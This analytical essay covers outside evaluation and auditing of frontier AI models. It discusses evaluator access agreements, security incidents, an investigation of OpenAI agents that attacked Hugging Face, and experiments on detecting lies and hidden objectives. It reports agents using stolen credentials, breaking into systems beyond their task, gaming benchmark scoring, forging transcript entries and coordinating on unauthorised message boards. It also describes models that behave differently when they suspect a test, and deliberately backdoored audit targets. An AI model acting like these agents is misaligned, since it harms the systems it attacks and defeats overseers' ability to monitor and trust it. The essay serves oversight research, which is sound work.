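Government testers also rely on agreements with developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reports that those agreements covered new models before and after release. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

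Developers frequently give CAISI model versions with reduced or removed safeguards, like the "railfree" model that METR received. Staff from across the government can join the tests, and the agreements allow work in classified settings. This is an advantage in assessing some weapons risks, because a company or nonprofit may lack the classified knowledge needed to judge whether an answer is dangerous. The developers' Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside assessment can be especially helpful in such areas.

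Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to RUSI. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the result with its American counterpart. The number of assessments shows that government testing is well established, but not how much access testers had to each model. NIST's announcement does not mention access to weights, training data or a company's monitoring systems.

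The American agreements mainly serve to inform the government and encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily. NIST did not promise to publish the results, so the public may learn less from a government test with excellent access than from a redacted METR report. Governments can also change what their testers look for. RUSI notes that CAISI's mandate shifted towards national security in 2025, and NIST has renegotiated earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives.

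### Why developers limit access, and how evaluators respond

METR's record supports some of the developers' concerns about security. METR (2026) describes two incidents it considers near misses. In March, an attacker found a dashboard that a METR researcher had put online to control AI agents on a personal cloud computer. The researcher had built it with AI-written code, and a flaw had silently turned off the login. The attacker asked an agent for the key to METR's account with a model developer and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use huge amounts of computing, and because the credits were free, so no bill revealed the theft.

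In May, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database to queries through its public website. The database included some output from sensitive models, which METR had put there by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

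The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. The researcher whose computer was hacked had no access to unreleased models, so METR's internal barriers limited the damage. But a similar theft from a colleague with access to a "railfree" model, which has no safeguards, could have given a criminal three weeks' use of a powerful system.

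RUSI, with support from Google, identified seven security risks of outside evaluation: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after a test should have ended. METR's incidents involved stolen credentials and accidental exposure. RUSI proposes matching precautions to the type of access, so an evaluator who only sends prompts would not need the same controls as one who can inspect the model's internals. Under this approach, the risk of stolen weights would not justify refusing a test that never exposes them.

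To prevent leaks, METR also sorts information into six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model know which developer made it and can see its outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename. New employees practise answering awkward questions without revealing secrets. After the incidents, METR hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending. These precautions are reasonable, although the March incident began when a researcher put METR's credentials on a computer that METR did not control.

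The rules also limit public criticism by people who know a great deal about unreleased models. METR's staff may use only public information when they comment on AI developers, and METR asks them to avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that a company has nothing close to a certain capability.

An evaluator can also work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, so that less information leaves the company. But this makes the evaluator easier to watch. Reuters reported that one proposal would have a company's employees observe embedded teams. Staff may be reluctant to describe a safety problem in front of a colleague, and METR has asked developers to allow private interviews.

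Outside testing also takes up staff time. Anthropic once said that working with METR had required "significant science and engineering support". A commenter on *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators*, apparently someone involved in the work, said Anthropic was rebuilding its systems at the time and struggled to keep the model running for METR with the right access controls. Both organisations also kept changing their contact people. The commenter suggested that once ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too. That would make outside access routine, though someone would still have to maintain it.

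Repeating a developer's tests can be even more expensive. The Frontier Model Forum cites the time and computing power required, and says that few outside organisations are qualified to do rigorous and secure assessments. OpenAI therefore asked outsiders, including METR, to review its methods for estimating the worst harm a malicious user could cause by fine-tuning its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI changed its tests in response to the reviewers' comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations. Such a review costs less than repeating the experiments, but it can miss errors that appear only when someone runs them.

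There is no common standard for deciding when such limits go too far. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

### Unpaid work, free credits and good relations

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, with money or by subsidising their use of its models, and says payment never depends on the result. An assessor may still want to be hired again. METR avoids this problem by taking no payment for its assessments. Donations provide most of its income, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. Its donors include AISI, and it has a contract to advise the European AI Office.

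METR does accept "significant free tokens", which are credits for using the companies' models. The $600,000 theft shows how much such credits can be worth. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably buy a lot of ordinary use itself, but it would still need the developer's agreement to access an unreleased model or a company's internal records.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked with the developers on 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. METR can test a closed model through an ordinary account once it is on sale, but most of the work on its list would have been much harder without the developers' cooperation.

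METR has nevertheless published results that were awkward for its partners. In March a METR staff member reported new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, seven months before the similar findings about OpenAI. METR's November report said that Anthropic was speeding up, less than two months after the company's chief executive had called for a slowdown. When METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic risk report in May, it published both its original assessment and a version that took account of planned changes to the report, with an appendix on the differences. This is good evidence that METR can criticise the companies it works with, but readers cannot see which criticisms it decided not to make.

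Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In a public letter in September, evaluators asked for protection from retaliation. A general promise not to retaliate might not be enough, because a developer that cut off an evaluator for criticising it could blame security or a lack of staff time. Retaliation would be easier to recognise if a contract guaranteed access for a fixed period and let the developer end it early only for stated reasons.

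## An incident investigation with a fixed scope: METR and Redwood at OpenAI

About a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, it brought in two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher to study how its agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the conditions they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had far more evidence than an ordinary evaluator gets, but OpenAI chose the dates, and the agreement limited the questions they could investigate. Their report therefore covers one week of the agents' behaviour in detail but contains little about how OpenAI trained or supervised them.

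### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators reached an agreement on July 29, 2026. It covered seven questions:

- which models took part in the attack, and whether OpenAI intended them for release
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed
- whether they took steps to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together, and how
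- whether the ExploitGym benchmark contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI requested the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into its systems, and how well the company investigated and repaired the damage.

The agreement covered June 26 to July 13. OpenAI told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to the internal package service on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. The end date agrees with Hugging Face's account and with the records the investigators read, but checking the start date was out of scope. Nearly all the investigators' data came from July 7 or later. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the agreement covered neither.

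The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, which OpenAI's staff collected, and spoke to nine of the company's researchers in some depth. The investigators also could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had by then cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. They could read what the agents had done but could not test, for example, whether the model would have behaved differently if the instructions had warned that some tasks might be impossible.

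As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free credits, and the team used about $400,000 worth in six days. The team used them for AI analysis of the transcripts, so the credits were closer to a research tool than a fee, but the investigators depended on OpenAI for both the evidence and the tool they used to analyze it.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private version. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except in the places marked in the text.

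OpenAI sent comments or redactions on four occasions between August 2 and August 24. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR had reported no change of tone after OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol summary in June. Some of the later changes may well have improved the report, but the public cannot compare the drafts.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

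The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the messages that agents had left for each other in the package service, and from transcripts that each recorded a single agent's actions and written reasoning.

OpenAI had planned only one visit, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they had little time with the wider data and did not know how complete it was.

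OpenAI invited them back. On August 3 they sent a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen all the relevant activity, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe its gaps. OpenAI chose to continue, saying that assembling the full data would take much longer.

During the second visit, on August 5 and 6, the team tested how much was missing from the roughly 285 transcripts. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face to their authors in the transcripts and succeeded for three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15. With such a small sample, three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 48%, and six out of 15 with 16% to 68%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

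The gap arose because OpenAI's staff had selected transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A search like this finds only the signs that someone thought to include. For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI used a simpler rule, similar to one the investigators had proposed. It supplied the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that contained the message board's address. These 1,196 transcripts brought the total to about 1,300.

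The wider data changed the report considerably. The investigators could now trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and reconstruct how hundreds of agents had divided up their work. After the second visit, they had still been very unsure how sophisticated this coordination was. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that directed much of the others' work. They had previously taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

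The most important discovery was that at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that agents had deliberately created. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and an earlier scan for deception had missed them. If the investigators had based their report on the first visit alone, they would probably have treated the transcripts as a more faithful record than they were.

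### What a sample of 100 messages can show

To check the final set of transcripts, the investigators drew 100 random messages from those posted between July 7 and July 13, excluding files. An AI agent then searched the transcripts for the moment each message was written. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it identified a likely author but not the action, in some cases because the transcript ended too early or a computer reset had erased part of it. It found no author for the last message. The report's detailed breakdown lists seven messages with a likely author but no identified action, so its rows add up to 101, and one message may appear twice.

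Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. These figures are rough because they come from a sample of 100. For the share contained in the transcripts, 93 out of 100 gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%. For the agents' share, 99 out of 100 gives an interval from just under 95% to almost 100%. "Well over 95%" is a fair description of the best estimate, but the sample does not quite rule out a figure slightly below 95%.

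The board held about 63,000 messages that were not files. If agents outside the dataset wrote 1% of them, that is about 630 messages, and the upper limit of the interval is about 3,400. A larger sample would have reduced this uncertainty with little extra effort, since an AI agent did the searching. With ten failures in 1,000 messages, for example, the lower limit would have been about 98%. The investigators had some support from a separate calculation, which suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

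Even a very large sample would leave two other limits. The test counted every message equally, so an agent that posted once and did something important could be missing from the transcripts without much effect on the result. The investigators drew the sample from the same message board OpenAI had used to select most of the transcripts, so the test would not reveal a missing agent that had attacked Hugging Face without using the board. The earlier search for signs of intrusion reduces this risk, because it did not depend only on the board. Agents also communicated in other places, but scans of the transcripts suggested that these carried a small minority of the messages.

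The choice of dates weakened the evidence even for the week that was in scope. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the message board, so they could probably have changed or deleted earlier messages before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had done so, since agents had little reason to and the attempts the investigators saw had failed. But they could not check, because the transcripts from those later days were out of scope. For the same reason, their finding that agents had not managed to rewrite their own past records applies only up to July 13.

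### Using a suspect model to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI switched off the filters that would have blocked this work and, by the third visit, let the team process ten times as much text per minute as at the start. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

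The investigators caught several errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

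This matters more for some findings than for others. A count of messages is fairly easy to verify, but it is harder to verify that agents often tried to get past automated security checks and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. That finding came from GPT-5.6 Sol's scans, and a model biased in the agents' favor would be likely to err in that direction. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but they also had a stake in the result. A second scan with another developer's model would have been a useful check. An open-weight model could have run on OpenAI's own computers, so no transcript would have had to leave the company.

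The investigation still improved on the first accounts of the agents' motives. In July, The Decoder had described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. About 60% were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring, while roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives often overlapped.

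### Checked, accepted or out of scope

Wijk and colleagues usually say where they relied on OpenAI. The table groups some of their main claims by the evidence behind them and lists questions they could not address.

| Claim or question | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Investigators checked it | Messages and transcripts |
| About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | Investigators checked it | AI scan of all the transcripts |
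| Agents often knew that the attack was outside their task | Investigators checked it | Written reasoning, mainly in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts |
| OpenAI had not redacted the transcripts | OpenAI's word | The investigators noticed no redactions |
| No critical steps took place between June 26 and July 6 | OpenAI's word | The investigators saw one transcript from before July 6 |
| OpenAI never intended to release the research model | OpenAI's word | The investigators could not run the model |
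| Did OpenAI's safeguards work as they should? | Not addressed | Outside the seven questions |
| How did training lead to this behaviour? | Not addressed | Outside the seven questions |
| Was the attack part of a wider pattern? | Not addressed | Outside the seven questions |
| Will OpenAI's changes prevent a repeat? | Not addressed | Outside the seven questions |
| What did the agents do inside OpenAI after July 13? | Not addressed | Outside the dates |

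The first group of claims also depended on OpenAI to some extent, because it supplied all the records. The investigators tested its data where they could. For example, they had estimated when each action took place, and OpenAI gave them the exact times of 20 actions. Most of the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes, though in another test one estimate was about nine hours off.

Other outsiders looked at some of the security questions. OpenAI said it had been working with advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of what the models did in its own network and in Hugging Face's. Their role was to help the company with its response rather than to report to the public.

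### How the scope compares with METR's own proposal

METR had published its ideas about such investigations on July 28, the day before the agreement. The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to record incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR also wanted each investigation to establish what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigation or at least review it.

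Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI agreement closely resembled ones in METR's proposal. But the agreement omitted three of METR's topics: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. The remaining questions were mostly about what had happened in July. The omitted topics are more relevant to whether it could happen again, and studying them properly would have required access to the research model and its training records.

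The question OpenAI added makes the omission of training more noticeable. The investigators could examine whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour, and found that it did. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat. But other models might give up on an impossible task or report it, and the investigators could not study why OpenAI's model was so persistent. A reader with only their report could easily blame the benchmark too much.

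OpenAI gave its own answer on the same day in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It reported that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI believes this began because it had trained models to work in teams, and they carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

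This explanation is plausible, and it reflects badly enough on OpenAI's training that the company had little reason to invent it. But the investigators could not confirm it. One researcher had told them about the teamwork training, but they could not investigate it further because it was out of scope. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, although OpenAI had read several drafts of theirs.

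The two accounts differ on at least one detail. Both describe an agent that found Hugging Face credentials on July 10, but Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials and OpenAI mentions 14. They may have counted at different moments. The investigators could have asked about the discrepancy if they had been able to read OpenAI's report.

### The dispute over independence

OpenAI called the work an independent investigation. Bogen asks who controls an evaluation, and in this case OpenAI and the investigators each controlled parts of it. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the evidence and could remove non-public findings. The two sides agreed the questions together. The investigators chose their methods and wrote the conclusions, which they stand by. They were independent in how they analysed the evidence but had much less control over what they could analyse.

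Criticism of the terms grew when other researchers found traces of the agents elsewhere. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on September 9, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) described nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had apparently communicated through the site for weeks. The researchers who found the posts suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June and had cut off their access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's apparent decision not to disclose the episode revived questions about its handling of the breach, including the narrow review and the few days the investigators spent on site.

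The German website is good evidence that the scope left out something important. Wijk and colleagues had written in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers said the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. They had heard of a wider pattern, but investigating it was not part of the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. People with no special access then found a large part of it on a public website.

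Blumenthal asked for answers by September 24 on why OpenAI had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests. The timeline in the investigators' report partly answers the second question. OpenAI did not supply all the data they requested on August 3, but on August 14 it agreed to provide most of a revised list. Blumenthal also called for mandatory independent audits and described the METR and Redwood investigation as an audit, although it did not measure OpenAI against any standard.

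His letter also shows how the findings can become distorted as they spread. Blumenthal wrote that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider operation. The part of the report he cites describes agents that risked or gave up their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn how it was scored. This cooperation was unauthorised, but it was not a plan to act as decoys.

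The investigators defend the exercise partly because they had access while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, a stage when they think outsiders are very valuable. OpenAI's staff answered questions during an unusually busy period and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents.

The record of the three visits supports much of this. Because the investigators doubted the first set of transcripts, OpenAI measured how much relevant activity was missing and then assembled a much better set. OpenAI also used the investigators' work in its own report. An outside team that arrived months later might have read a finished account without learning that the first set had left out most of the relevant activity.

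But the investigation depended heavily on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI had agreed to two days, and the original plan did not oblige it to invite the team back. If OpenAI had not done so, the investigators would have had to publish a far weaker report or none. The need for future access also influenced this report, as it had the Frontier Risk Report. The investigators worried that they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

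The precedent's value will depend on which parts other companies copy. A developer could offer two days and a selection of transcripts and claim to be following OpenAI's example. It would be more useful to copy the later stages, in which the investigators helped decide how to search for data and tested whether the data was complete. An agreement could also let investigators extend the date range when evidence points outside it, or at least let them report that the company refused.

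Future investigators may also have less written reasoning to read. This team relied heavily on the agents' reasoning, which revealed their motives and often their doubts. Blumenthal noted that OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra, released a week after the report, as "less monitorable". He added that safety researchers, including some who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had warned that technical changes in the model could make a similar investigation harder.

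## How access changes what an auditor can find: controlled experiments

The METR and Redwood investigators at OpenAI could not repeat their work with more access or less to see how their conclusions would change. Researchers can do this with models they control. They build a known flaw into a model, or choose a property they can measure exactly, and compare what auditors find under different kinds of access. The natural baseline is what an auditor can learn from outputs alone.

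### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 3,000 requests and gets no dangerous answers. If the chatbot fails on a fraction p of requests and the tests are independent, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the tester rules out any failure rate that would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

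After 3,000 tests with no failures, this 95% upper bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000 requests. If customers send a million requests a day, the model could still give about 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but these tests cannot show that. The tester would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure a day. A flaw that appears once in a million requests has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3,000 tests.

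Even this modest bound holds only if the tests are independent and the grading is accurate. If the tester wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 30 times, but the rewording doesn't affect the answers, there are only 100 independent tests and the bound rises to 3%. If the graders miss half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles.

The bound also applies only to the version the tester examined and to requests like those in the sample, so it may not hold after the developer updates the model. Testing can also miss behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained a model to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. A tester who never claimed to work there could run a million tests without seeing the behaviour. Attackers search for wording that works rather than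 choosing requests at random, and once one of them finds it, others can use it repeatedly.

Running more tests will not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied how often OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as deliberately hiding relevant information. Removing passages from o3's written reasoning in which it speculated about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who saw only o3's answers would have underestimated how often it acted covertly.

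### The case against relying on outputs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the general argument before most of these experiments were done. A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter. The tester cannot guarantee how the system behaves from any finite number of queries without added assumptions, such as those behind the 3/n bound.

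The paper describes several things an auditor could do with more access, such as using gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the model would change the output. An automated search that follows gradients can find failures much faster than trial and error. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from such searches. Researchers ran them on open-weight models, where they could compute the gradients, and the resulting prompts also worked on the closed models. This example supports the value of gradients, but it also shows that outsiders can sometimes get part of the benefit without the developer's help.

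An auditor who can fine-tune a model can also look for abilities that the model would not show in ordinary use. Safety training often hides a dangerous ability without removing it, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can bring it back.

The third option is to inspect the model's internal computations. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservative and liberal users what each group wants to hear. Black-box tests can rule this out only in the conversations the auditor tried. Showing that the model's activations contain no information about the user's politics would be stronger evidence, because the model can't adapt its answers to information it doesn't have. In practice, though, the auditor could show only that one detector failed to find the information, and a better detector might succeed.

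Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it provides direct evidence about the system and the same methods work whatever is inside. They also argued that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That assumption is reasonable for a simple credit-scoring model, but the o3 experiment shows that it can fail for a model that recognises tests.

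The two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit but not sufficient. Neither paper establishes how much more an auditor would find with each additional kind of access.

### Varying access, data and computing power

Sarah Cen, who defended black-box access as a minimum, has since helped measure how access changes what an auditor can find. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out an audit in place of a human, and varied the resources available to it.

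The researchers increased the probe's access in steps. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's output. At the next, it also received a measure of the model's confidence. It then received the numbers from the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of processing between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers separately varied the data (the number of queries or transcripts) and the compute (the size of the probe), and ran each combination 64 times with different random choices. They plotted the combinations that worked equally well to see when more data or compute made up for less access.

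The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data so they knew the true gap for each. The probe received 4 to 100 queries and the model's responses. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes that were not very small. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

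This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to estimate it. An auditor could also estimate the gap by subtracting one average from the other, which takes almost no computing power. The benefit of compute may therefore come partly from using a neural network to make the estimate.

The second task was to detect manipulated answers from a dishonest developer. For example, an auditor might ask how a lending model would treat one applicant, and the developer might send back the model's response to a different applicant. In the experiment, the researchers chose the most similar substitute that reversed the model's decision. The probe had to detect the switch, using 1,500 more small classifiers.

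The researchers scored the probe by its AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen manipulated answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

With outputs alone, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of how much data or compute it had, because a plain yes or no contains no sign that it belongs to another applicant. Averaged over the different amounts of data and compute, the confidence score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these raised the average score to about 0.69, which is useful but far from reliable. More data helped only up to about 100 queries per model.

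The finding depends on the developer running the model and sending back the results. An auditor who could run the model on a computer they controlled would not need to detect the switch, because they could compute the right answer themselves. The experiment also assumes that the hidden-layer data comes from the substituted input. A determined developer might fake that data too, although Goyal and colleagues expect that faking several layers consistently would be harder than faking one answer.

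**Detecting lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Each model received an instruction to answer truthfully or to deceive, and then a question about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

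| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The figures are average AUROC scores. A probe given 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than one given 30 times as many transcripts but no hidden layers. Access to the first layer added 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor could therefore get most of the benefit without seeing the whole network.

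The benefit of full access also depended on the model. The probe scored 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's when it used only the text of the replies. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model and 0.08 for Google's. A rule based on tests of Google's model could therefore give auditors of Mistral's model too little access.

### When the lies are new

An auditor usually does not know in advance how a model might deceive people, so Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on types of lie that were absent from the probes' training. In one, a model denied knowing something when the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a different answer than it did under neutral conditions. In a third, it lied about itself during a game.

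With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. For the changed answers, the probes scored 0.49 on Meta's model and 0.47 on Mistral's, no better than guessing. Adding hidden layers slightly lowered scores on this type of lie, and more training data often made the probes worse on new lies in general.

The probes had probably learned to recognise signs of an instruction to lie, which were common in their training examples, rather than dishonesty itself. On Meta's model, performance fell least in the game, where the model could also be told to lie. Extra access gave the probes more detail about their training examples, but much of that detail was irrelevant elsewhere. For an auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of deception, 0.67 is therefore a better guide to what to expect than 0.99.

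These experiments are only indirect evidence about closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and three small hidden layers, and were trained on artificial data. The language models were much more realistic, but the researchers used them in only one kind of audit. They chose open-weight models because they needed to control every level of access themselves.

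The experiments also gave no access beyond the model's hidden layers. They did not test what an auditor could find by studying training data, fine-tuning the model or choosing each question in response to the last answer, as a human tester would. A better auditing method might score higher with the same resources. The experiments are strong evidence that the value of access depends on the task, but the exact trade-offs may not carry over to other models.

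### The auditing game of 2025

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published an experiment with human auditors and a wider range of access. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to find it.

The model's hidden objective was to give answers that a reward model would score highly, even when this made them worse for users. A reward model is a second model that developers often use to score answers during training, so that the main model learns to produce answers that score well. The researchers wrote documents about invented flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it did not belong. They trained the main model on these documents, then trained it to exploit the flaws and hide that it was doing so.

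Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had only API access. Goyal and colleagues attribute success to access to the weights and training data.

This result fits the argument for deeper access, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with only API access. The extra access also included both the model's weights and its training data. Some of the training documents described the invented flaws, so a team could find important clues by searching the text without examining the weights. The game supports giving auditors access to more than the model's outputs, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from the model's internals.

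In July 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game many times, which human teams cannot do once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents often settled on an early idea and stopped looking for alternatives. When Anthropic used more computing power to run many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42% with no change in access.

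Anthropic found that both interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. But it developed and tested the agents on the same game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B so that others could study it. One black-box technique, asking the model to continue a third-person description of "the assistant", had revealed information about the original model's flaws in 11.4% of samples, but it almost never worked on the new version. The researchers found a pattern in the activations that appeared when the new model exploited many of the different flaws. However, they already knew what they were looking for, and in ordinary Llama the pattern also appeared in text about chemistry and technology. They did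 not run a new game with human teams, so they could not say whether the pattern would have led an auditor to the answer.

### When tools for looking inside do not help

Larger experiments have found a less consistent benefit from looking inside the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation.

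With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, and the agent studied the results. An ordinary chat window does not let users request raw continuations, so the most successful black-box tester still had more access than the public has.

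Tools that used a model's internals helped mainly when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker form of training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had received the stronger form, they lowered it by more than three percentage points.

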